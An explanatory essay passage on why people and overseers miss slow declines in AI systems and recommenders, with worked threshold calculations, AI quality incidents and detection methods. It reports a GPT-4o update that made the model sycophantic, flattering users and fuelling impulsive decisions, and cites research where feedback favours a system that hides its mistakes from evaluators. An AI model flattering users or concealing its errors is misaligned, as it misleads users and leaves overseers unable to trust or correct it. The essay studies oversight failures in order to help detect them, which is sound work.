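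The peer reviewers disagreed about how much can be learned from such a model. Their comments appear in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. One reviewer thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that more is always better. Another objected that engineers build AI systems for specific tasks and test their objectives before relying on them. The model is best read as an account of one mechanism, with no claim about how often it operates.

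### Regular review as a remedy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is for a person to review the state of the world at regular intervals. At each review, the person can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Review alone does not guarantee a limit on how far an unmeasured quality can fall. Between two reviews, a system could ruin the diversity of its content for a negligible gain in revenue, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps to raise the proxy.

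The person also needs to choose the right proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resource that the increase uses. In the example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x), so the lowest attribute has the highest sensitivity. By Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and assigns them the same values as the person does, any efficient improvement in the proxy also improves true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started.

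Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. If the system changes the world at a speed of at most ε and the person reviews it every δ days, the world moves by at most εδ between reviews. If that distance is short enough for Theorem 3 to apply, utility rises from one review to the next. The person updates the proxy at each review and can continue until the best attribute outside the proxy is worth as much at the margin as those inside it. One reviewer compared this to climbing a hill in small uphill steps. On this account, smaller steps are always at least as safe.

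Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes. In the recommendation example, this would prevent any gain if the whole resource were already in use, because A and B could rise only if C and D fell. A reviewer also pointed out that holding attributes constant can do harm. If the height of a growing tree were an omitted attribute, the system would have to keep cutting the tree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. At each review, the person picks the attributes with the highest and lowest attribute sensitivities as the proxy, and the system holds the rest constant. But the person then has to measure diversity and include it in the proxy, which the designers had found too costly.

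### What the guarantee assumes about the person

At every review, the person in the model sees the exact state of the world and its whole history since the start. They therefore have no detection threshold and can compare the current state with any earlier one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

The person must also know which attributes matter most at the margin. One of the NeurIPS reviewers argued that this requires knowing the true utility function, and that anyone who knew it could simply give it to the system. This is a strong objection to the remedy as a practical method, but slightly overstated, because ranking attributes at the present state takes less knowledge than specifying their value in every possible state. Someone who ranks them wrongly still loses the guarantee.

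Some later work relaxes the assumption that the person sees everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a human evaluator observes only part of what happens. In one example, the evaluator's feedback can lead to a reward that favours a system that hides its mistakes over one that would serve the evaluator better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats the true reward as an idealization that developers can only approximate, for instance with independent tests or expert review.

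A perceptual threshold is a milder limit than either of these, because the system hides nothing and the overseer looks directly at the attribute that is falling.

### Adding a perceptual threshold

The following calculation adds such an overseer to the recommendation example. Its starting values, step sizes and threshold are invented and do not come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

Suppose that A and B start at 1 and C and D at 7. The squares add up to 100, so the whole resource is in use, and utility is 16. The system then raises A and B together, which forces C and D down together. Since 2A² + 2C² = 100,

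C = √(50 − A²)

The last column of the table shows how much C falls for each further unit of A, which is A divided by C.

| A and B | C and D | Utility | Fall in C per further unit of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 16.0 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 6.61 | 18.2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| 6.3 | 3.21 | 19.0 | 1.96 |
| 6.98 | 1.13 | 16.2 | 6.17 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | – |

At the start, the trade is very good because each unit of revenue gained reduces diversity by only 0.14 units. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5 and their sensitivities are the same. Every step after that lowers utility.

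Now suppose that the overseer notices a fall in C only if it is at least 5% since the last review, and that A rises by h between reviews. The percentage fall in C from one review to the next is roughly

100 · A · h / (50 − A²)

With h = 0.1, the first step lowers C by 0.2%. At the peak, each step lowers it by about 2%, so the overseer sees nothing unusual when the trade stops being worthwhile. The falls keep growing, and the overseer reacts when C has dropped 5.6% since the last review, from 3.40 to 3.21. By then, A has reached 6.3 and C is 54% below its starting value.

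The table shows how the overseer's reaction depends on step size. In the last two rows, the overseer compares C with its original value instead.

| Compares C with | Rise in A per review | Reviews before reacting | A at reaction | Total fall in C | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last review | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 9% | 18.8 |
| Last review | 0.25 | 17 | 5.25 | 32% | 20.0 |
| Last review | 0.1 | 53 | 6.3 | 54% | 19.0 |
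| Last review | 0.01 | 598 | 6.98 | 84% | 16.2 |
| Last review | 0.001 | 6,062 | 7.06 | 95% | 14.8 |
| Original state | 0.1 | 15 | 2.5 | 6% | 18.2 |
| Original state | 0.01 | 141 | 2.41 | 5% | 18.1 |

An overseer who compares quality with its level at the last review reacts later when the steps are smaller. With steps of 0.01, nearly all the gain has disappeared by the time they react, and with steps of 0.001, utility is lower than if nobody had used the system. An overseer who compares with a fixed reference reacts at almost the same point whatever the step size.

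The overseer who compares with the last review notices the decline only because it speeds up, whereas the losses in the earlier example stayed at 1%. An overseer whose reference follows recent experience, as in the earlier model, would react sooner than this one but later than an overseer with a fixed reference.

The exact 5% limit is a simplification, because real observers are noisy. An overseer with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 30 false alarms in 598 reviews, so a few early reports would not stand out from these.

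The threshold is also a guess. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a study in which people noticed differences in diversity between lists of recommendations, but they were judging lists made to differ. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cautions that perceived diversity often does not match the usual formulas. A different threshold would change the numbers predictably, because the point at which the overseer reacts depends almost entirely on the step size divided by the threshold. With steps of 0.1, an overseer who could notice a 2% fall would react at A = 5.1, very close to the best point.

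### Noticing a fall does not show when to stop

The overseer with a fixed reference reacts much earlier, when A is about 2.5. But at that point each further unit of A lowers C by only 0.38 units, so the trade is still good. Someone who switched the system off at the first noticeable fall would get a utility of 18.2. The overseer who compared with the last review, and saw steps of 0.1, would get 19.0 despite noticing far too late.

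The overseer who sees steps of 0.25 comes closest to the peak by luck, because steps of that size make the falls noticeable at about the right time. An overseer can't tell from a 5% fall whether the trade is still worthwhile.

A higher threshold with a fixed reference would not solve the problem either. In this example, it is best to stop when C has fallen by 29% from its original value. If C and D counted twice as much towards utility, it would be best to stop when C had fallen by only 10%. Even an overseer who perceived C perfectly would need to know how much diversity is worth compared with revenue.

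An early alarm is still more useful than a late one. An overseer who notices at A = 2.5 can investigate and let the system continue if the trade seems worthwhile, but one who notices at A = 6.98 has already lost most of the gain.

A late alarm is also misleading. An overseer who reacts at A = 6.3 knows only that diversity has fallen by 5.6% since the last review, and may respond by restoring the previous version. That brings C back to 3.40, still 51% below its original value, or 83% below it with steps of 0.01. To recover the loss, the overseer has to know that it happened over hundreds of versions.

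In the model, the overseer can move the system back towards the peak at any time by putting C and D in the proxy instead of A and B. Real losses may be harder to reverse. For example, users who left a community because it became unpleasant may not return when it improves.

### Reviewing more often

The distance a system moves between reviews depends on its speed and the time between reviews, so an overseer can shorten it by reviewing more often. In the original model, this helps because each step is more likely to stay within the range where Theorem 3 applies. But reviewing more often hurts an overseer who compares the system only with its state at the last review.

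Suppose A rises by 0.1 a week. An overseer who reviews the system every ten weeks reacts after 20 weeks, when A is 3. One who reviews it every week reacts after 53 weeks, and one who reviews it ten times a week reacts after about 60 weeks, when the gain has almost gone.

The rare reviewer has an advantage only because they compare states that are further apart. If the overseer who reviews ten times a week compares C with its value ten reviews earlier, they react at A = 6.22, slightly before the weekly reviewer does. Frequent review is therefore harmless in itself and catches sudden failures sooner, but letting the reference move forward with every review is a mistake.

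Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, found that more frequent feedback made people focus too much on recent data and fail to compare several periods properly. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, the participants were undergraduates, and frequent reports harmed their decisions most when the data were noisy. The experiments did not test whether people notice a slow decline, but noisy data and comparisons over short periods make one hard to see.

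Institutions can also write the same kind of reference into their rules. The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may itself have been cleared this way. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third led back to devices without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. The paper describes this as a safety concern but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. The chains show how far a series of approvals can move from its origin, but a change of task doesn't mean that the devices got worse.

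The failed replication of the misconduct experiment suggested that gradual change does not always sway reviewers. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, auditors judged executives' decisions to misreport earnings similarly whether or not smaller indiscretions had come first. Professional auditors may compare accounts with a written standard, which would keep their reference point from shifting.

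Reviewers may become less careful as they review more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments per review on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

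Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. The results therefore justify checking whether reviewers are becoming less careful, but do not prove it.

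### Systems that change in jumps

Many real systems change through occasional releases, so their attributes may jump. If one update raised A from 1 to 6, C would fall by 47%, and even an overseer who compared the system only with how it was at the last review would notice.

Sudden changes are easier to detect than gradual ones, but they remove the guarantee of improvement, because Proposition 4 requires the system to change slowly enough for the overseer to correct it in time. A single update that took A from 1 to 7.05 would reduce utility to 15.2 before anyone could check.

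A small edit can also have a large effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that one misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect an entire class of later answers. However, developers can keep every version of a prompt, which lets them compare versions without relying on memory and restore any earlier one.

When drift and jumps occur together, the overseer may blame the jump for all of the damage. Suppose A has drifted from 1 to 5.5 in steps of 0.1 and an update then raises it to 6. C drops by 16% at once, and the overseer notices and cancels the update. This returns C to 4.44, and the overseer may consider the problem solved, although C is still 37% below its original value.

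People can also miss sudden changes to a recommendation system. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments in which a browser extension changed how many posts expressing partisan animosity people saw on the social network X. One group saw 91.2% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23.1% more. Afterwards, 74.2% of all participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

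The 74.2% includes control groups, whose feeds kept the usual number of such posts, so it does not measure how many users missed the 91.2% reduction. The posts may also have been a small part of each feed. Still, a large change in one kind of content may not make the feed look different overall. The 5% threshold in the calculation may therefore be much too optimistic for a user who is not specifically watching the attribute.

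### Noticing the consequences first

People might notice that they are bored without noticing that content has become less diverse. In *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), some long-term users of recommendation systems complained that the systems kept suggesting familiar and similar items, which bored them or limited their horizons. These users had noticed a lack of diversity without measuring it, and some blamed too much personalization.

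This is a serious objection to the calculation, because an overseer who feels the overall effect of a trade has better information than one who watches diversity alone. Utility starts to fall only when further trading loses more than it gains.

But the overseer still needs a good reference. Suppose that the overseer perceives overall utility, again with a 5% threshold:

| Compares utility with | Reaction with steps of 0.1 | Reaction with steps of 0.01 |
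|---|---|---|
| The best state so far | A = 6.4, utility 18.8 | A = 6.32, utility 19.0 |
| The last review | A = 7.0, utility 16.0 | never |

An overseer who compares each state with the best one so far keeps about three-quarters of the maximum gain, almost regardless of step size. An overseer who compares it with the state at the last review does worse than someone who watches C, because the rise in revenue offsets part of the loss of diversity and overall utility changes by a smaller percentage at each step. With steps of 0.01, the system drives C and D to zero without this overseer noticing.

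Consequences can also arrive late. If A rises by 0.1 a week and users take ten weeks to become bored, A rises by another unit before anyone complains.

An overseer cannot always tell from complaints what to change. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, some users who had noticed that their recommendations covered different categories found them messy and wanted variety only within their interests. A company that responded to boredom by adding random categories might therefore replace one complaint with another. The people who notice a consequence also often do not control the proxy. Users may feel bored for months while the company sees only that revenue and engagement are rising.

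## Have users and developers noticed when AI models got slightly worse?

Users of AI models have noticed several recent declines that the developers' own tests missed. Some took weeks to discover, and users could rarely say what had gone wrong.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In early March 2026, the AI company Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software, had started doing worse work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the tool. The underlying models stayed the same.

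| Change | In effect | Days | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Anthropic's tests showed a slight drop in advance; users then complained |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Users |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | A broader test; Anthropic does not mention specific complaints |

The first change deliberately gave up some capability for speed. A model usually does better work if it reasons for longer, but some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that a medium reasoning setting would be much faster and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had expected a slight decline but misjudged whether the extra speed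 was worth it.

Some users missed the announcement. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the new default in an online discussion (bcherny (2026)), and one user replied that they had learned of it only when the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users kept the medium default, perhaps because they were happy with it or never looked at the setting.

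The bug was harder to trace, and finding the cause took more than a week. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can later refer to why it made a change. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the tool deleted it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed human and automated review and several kinds of test. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tried the public version.

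The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. If that means a user's tasks failed 23% of the time instead of 20%, an ideal observer would need about 1,700 tasks to be confident of the difference, so hardly any user could have established it in four days.

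Anthropic says the overall delay occurred because early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor tests reproduced the problems at first. It also says the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Only the first change was in effect before 26 March, so complaints from the first three weeks must have resulted from that change or some other cause, or been mistaken.

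InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude was reasoning less and had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away.

Cherny objected that the tool had stopped showing the model's reasoning, so the saved files might make it look as if reasoning had disappeared. Laurenzo had also dated a 67% fall in reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny said a February update that let the model decide how long to reason would have contributed. His reply did not mention the deletion bug. Laurenzo's records were good evidence that something had changed, but they could not identify the causes, partly because the tool's record-keeping had also changed.

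### The routing error of August 2025

Anthropic had a similar incident the year before. The company's log of it, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first of several bugs to 5 August. The bug sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, according to snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a summary of Anthropic's full report. On 29 August, a change in how the company spread requests across servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

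An average over all requests would have hidden the early stage. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20% of the time instead of 10%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.08%. Even in the worst hour, it would reach only 11.6%.

But the misrouting tended to affect the same users repeatedly. In this example, a user whose requests were all misrouted would see the failure rate double, which an ideal observer could establish after about 100 requests. That user would have much better evidence than anyone watching the average, but could not tell whether other people had the same problem.

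By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. That was about three weeks after the routing error began, but only days after two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which is much easier to spot than a slight drop in quality. So the complaints don't show that users had noticed the routing error while it was rare.

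Users correctly noticed that quality had fallen, but they were often wrong about the cause. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting the models or had secretly replaced them, which the company denied. Anthropic fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and said that detailed user reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

According to a passage of the full report quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, the company's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The autopilot that counteracted its own faulty trim hid a problem in the same way. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples to study.

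### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

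Users reacted quickly, probably in part because the update reached everyone within two days, whereas Anthropic's faults affected scattered groups.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They were concerned about its tone and style but did not specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called this the wrong decision.

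The user trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was relying partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge the result. OpenAI believes that the added ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

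OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but it does not say how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell whether the testers were sensitive to a real problem or readily objected to anything unfamiliar, so this case doesn't show that companies should trust their expert testers over their measurements.

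### Complaints without a large fault

Investigating users' complaints does not always reveal a large fault. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was getting worse. OpenAI's main measurements and its staff's own use showed no decline, but the company assigned engineers to look for causes full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

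Users had also begun to work in longer sessions. More of these ran so long that the tool had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and doing so repeatedly made the model less accurate. Users could therefore get worse results even if the model itself had not changed.

People may also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers included only models whose versions were fixed and followed the votes on each pair from May 2023 to August 2024.

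For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024, when the site collected most of its votes, people who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

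Harder questions could explain part of the rise, and the data can't rule this out because they don't include the questions. But votes also became harsher on easy English questions, by 1.30 points a month. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as better models appeared, whereas standards that follow a declining service would fall. Rising standards make an unchanged model seem to get worse, so a company that counts complaints would get more false alarms each year.

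### Experiments with silent changes

Few experiments have secretly switched a model and asked people whether they noticed. In the most direct one, *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of facial recognition. Each person did eight searches, each using a randomly chosen model, either one from 2017 or a much better one from 2021. After each search, they said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

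| | Said the model was different | Said it was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed | 57% | 43% |
| Model did not change | 62% | 38% |

People reported a change slightly more often when there had been none than when there had been one. These rates give a d′ of about −0.1, so participants had essentially no ability to detect the switch. Mohanty and colleagues say that people were better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed, but this difference only reflects participants' readiness to answer "different".

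The newer model returned an average of 20 possible matches, compared with 378 for the older one, and the screen displayed the number each time. But most searches used a new photograph, so the results would have varied even with the same model. People also had only one search in which to judge the model they were using.

On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the newer model's accuracy 34 on average and the older model's 18. This difference was clear across 2,016 searches, but it did not appear in participants' direct answers, and individuals could not use it to tell one search from the next. The changes were random and half were improvements, so the experiment does not show how long people would take to notice a lasting decline.

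The researchers then told ten regular users of a photo-identification website about the newer model and let them switch between the two. Most preferred the newer one, but they disagreed about how the models differed. Some thought the older one was slower, although both retrieved results equally fast. Claude's users had also noticed a real difference but guessed its cause incorrectly.

Other studies provide less direct evidence:

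- In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people used a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one for about 15 minutes each. Many said at first that they had noticed no difference, but listed some when the researchers asked them to think harder.
- *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) comes closer to gradual change. As people talked with a chatbot, the gap between their opinions and the chatbot's narrowed, but they perceived much less narrowing than the researchers measured.
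- AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment with 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that inserted labelled advertisements. Half of those people said they had not noticed any advertising.
- Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, found that 246 people judged a chatbot's behaviour more accurately when they could see a display of its internal state. They did not test whether people could tell when a particular change had happened.

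### Incidents that nobody notices

The declines in Claude, Claude Code and GPT-4o all began with discrete changes. Engineers could date a change, reverse it and compare the tool with and without it. The routing error became much more common, but largely because of another discrete change on 29 August. In Codex, by contrast, engineers found a mixture of small faults and gradual shifts in how people used the tool. None of these cases shows whether users would notice a model that got slightly worse every week for a year.

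The list also contains only faults that somebody noticed. Suppose companies make 100 harmful changes, 20 large and 80 small. Users notice 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, and the companies publish an account of every change users notice. Readers would learn of 18 large faults and 8 small ones. They might conclude that most faults are large and that users catch them all, although users caught only 26 of the 100.

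Nobody outside AI companies knows how many changes they make. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* mentions five announced updates that affected one person's use of ChatGPT in October 2025 alone, plus an unknown number of unannounced ones.

Some faults can escape notice until engineers look for them. Anthropic measured the 3% drop only because it was already investigating other complaints. The Codex team was checking for delays when it found a fault that could add 50 milliseconds to a request, as much as the search service in the earlier example slows down in ten weeks. OpenAI's routine monitoring of delays had shown no clear problem.

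## What helps people detect slow decline?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because it still had the previous version. A stored version can also help before anyone suspects a fault, because reviewers can compare its answers with the current version's.

### Comparing with a stored sample

The participant who closed her eyes during the colour films had to remember the first frame. Someone with both frames on the desk can compare them directly, which turns a memory task into a discrimination task. This removes two sources of error, because a memory of the first frame is imprecise and may also have shifted to resemble the current one.

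Suppose a service's answers have become 10 points worse on a 100-point scale, and a reviewer's impression of any one answer is typically off by 10 points. The table shows how often the reviewer would correctly judge today's answer to be worse. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the reviewer compares today's answer with | Judges it worse |
|---|---|
| An answer from January, on the same screen | 76% |
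| A memory of January that is typically off by 20 points | 67% |
| The same memory after moving halfway to the present | 59% |

Repeating the comparison helps more when reviewers see old and new answers side by side on a screen than when they compare new answers with their memory of old ones. Errors in side-by-side judgments vary from pair to pair and average out, while an error in remembering January's answers affects every comparison in the same way. A reviewer who remembers those answers as 20 points worse than they were may conclude that the service has improved, however many new answers they read.

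The reviewer should also not know which answer is old, because a reviewer who has heard complaints may find the decline they expect. Blinding the reviewer also makes the false alarm rate easy to calculate, because the old answer should win half the time if nothing has changed. With 50 pairs, a company that reports a decline when the old answer wins at least 32 would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch the 10-point decline about 98% of the time.

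Dermatologists use stored photographs for a similar reason, since most early melanomas change visibly over months. According to Goodson et al. (2010), patients can often spot changing moles, but only a side-by-side comparison can reliably confirm the change. Side-by-side judgments also hold up when people's standards shift, as those on Chatbot Arena did, because the shift affects both answers.

The main difficulty is that someone has to save the sample before knowing what will decline, and questions saved in January may no longer resemble what users ask in December. Keeping the old version running solves this, because reviewers can put new questions to both versions, but it takes more resources than keeping a file of answers. Comparison also can't reveal errors that the reviewer can't recognise, and a reviewer who likes flattery may prefer the more sycophantic answer.

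### Adding up small differences

Charts can help people detect declines that are too small to see in any one pair of observations. A control chart plots repeated measurements against a fixed normal level. A CUSUM chart, described earlier for an inspector's errors, adds up small deviations from that level.

In the following invented series, a page normally takes 1,000 milliseconds to load, and its weekly average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. From week 8, the page is 20 milliseconds slower. Each week, the chart subtracts 1,010 milliseconds from the average and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero if it would become negative, and signals when the total reaches 80.

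| Week | Average (ms) | Total | Week | Average (ms) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 0 | 8 | 1,030 | 20 |
| 2 | 985 | 0 | 9 | 1,005 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,030 | 20 | 10 | 1,035 | 40 |
| 4 | 990 | 0 | 11 | 1,010 | 40 |
| 5 | 1,010 | 0 | 12 | 1,025 | 55 |
| 6 | 980 | 0 | 13 | 1,020 | 65 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 0 | 14 | 1,035 | 90 |

None of the slower weeks stands out, because the slowest is only 5 milliseconds slower than week 3, when the page was still normal. But the running total passes 80 in week 14.

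On average, this chart detects a 20-millisecond slowdown after about 8 weeks and raises a false alarm about once every 336 weeks. To match that false alarm rate, a rule that reacts to single readings would need a limit of 1,055 milliseconds, and it would take about 25 weeks to detect the slowdown. If the page slowed by 5 milliseconds a week, like the search service in the earlier example, the chart would signal after seven or eight weeks. The user in that example had only an even chance of reporting the slowdown in week 20.

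As in Gai's model, this works only if the normal level stays fixed. If the company reset that level each week to the average of the previous three weeks, the total for a page slowing by 5 milliseconds a week would rise only by chance.

It is less clear how much charts help people who read them by eye. In five simulations, anaesthetists from two hospitals watched several measurements and indicated when each one began to change. They noticed changes sooner on a graph of past values than on a table of numbers, with no difference in accuracy. But the graph lost its advantage when both displays showed the same number of past readings, so the amount of history probably mattered more than the format. They were also slower to detect changes when the display had more variables or flatter graphs. In a separate study, a simple trend-detection program found changes in simulated blood pressure faster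 and more accurately than four out of five anaesthetists.

Tan and colleagues recommend that automated inspectors show their recent trend and performance history, so that people consider scattered errors together instead of dismissing them one at a time. Their experiment did not include such a display. The anaesthetists' results make the recommendation plausible, but those simulations concerned changes during an operation, not over months.

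### Showing change as events

A display can also make a slow change more striking. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of showing a warming climate. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the two data sets so that their trends were equally strong.

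People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across 799 people, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), so a typical viewer of the lake data rated the impact higher than about 66% of those who saw temperatures.

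A larger perceived change is not necessarily a more accurate one. The question of how much the town had suffered, on a scale out of 10, has no correct answer, and the experiments did not measure how often people see change in a stable climate. The lake data may therefore have made people more willing to report a change without making them better at detecting one.

Two findings suggest that at least part of the effect is exaggeration. People who saw the lake data also thought the temperature had changed more, although their graph showed no temperatures, the team explains in *Informing the Boiling Frog* (Springer Nature Communities). In a follow-up, 73% of the lake group saw a sudden shift in the pattern, compared with 56% of the temperature group, according to SciCommBites. The underlying trend was gradual, and Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion", so the lake graph, which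 made change more noticeable, also misled more people on the only question that had a right answer.

The exaggeration may still be useful if people otherwise underestimate slow changes, as the research on Twitter posts about the weather suggests. But yes-or-no data can also hide a decline, depending on the threshold. Suppose a search page's average loading time rises from 1 second to 1.26 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds across searches. The share of searches that take more than 1.3 seconds rises from 16% to 45%, which looks alarming. The share that take more than 2 seconds rises from 0.04% to 0.7%, which few people would notice. A company that counts only complete failures may therefore miss a long decline before them.

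### Breaks and rotation

Better displays don't help someone who has stopped looking carefully. European rules limit airport baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by a 10-minute break or a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested this limit in the four-month airport study mentioned earlier, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*.

The 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour caught 85.5% of the artificial threats that the airport added to the images, and the 19 who kept to about 20 minutes caught 85.7%. The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, so this result is weak evidence about full hours. In an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues summarise, detection also declined when images came quickly. At more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

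In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, screeners performed equally well for an hour with or without breaks, but those who took breaks were less distressed. Short breaks did restore detection in Mackworth's clock test, where observers couldn't control the pace. Breaks therefore seem most useful when signals arrive quickly and the observer can't slow them down. Breaks also require extra staff, and when people set their own pace, comfort may be the better reason to provide them.

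These airport results don't show whether rotation helps more than rest, since screeners in both groups either took a break or moved to another position. Rotation also has a disadvantage when a decline lasts months, because a new overseer never saw the service in January and may take its present state as normal. Handing over a stored sample with the job would avoid this.

### Planted test items

Many airports add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to some X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection. Screeners learn straight away whether they have caught a planted threat, feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and the airport can measure how well each screener is doing. The planted images also make threats seem more common, which should counteract the strict criterion that people adopt when targets are rare.

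Laboratory experiments support this last purpose, but the benefit was limited to the kinds of target that were planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the displays. In one experiment, adding displays with planted targets and giving feedback on them raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no reliable increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students did not inspect more items, but were quicker to look at items that resembled the more common planted target. In another experiment, only one of the two letters was planted, and detection of the other did not improve.

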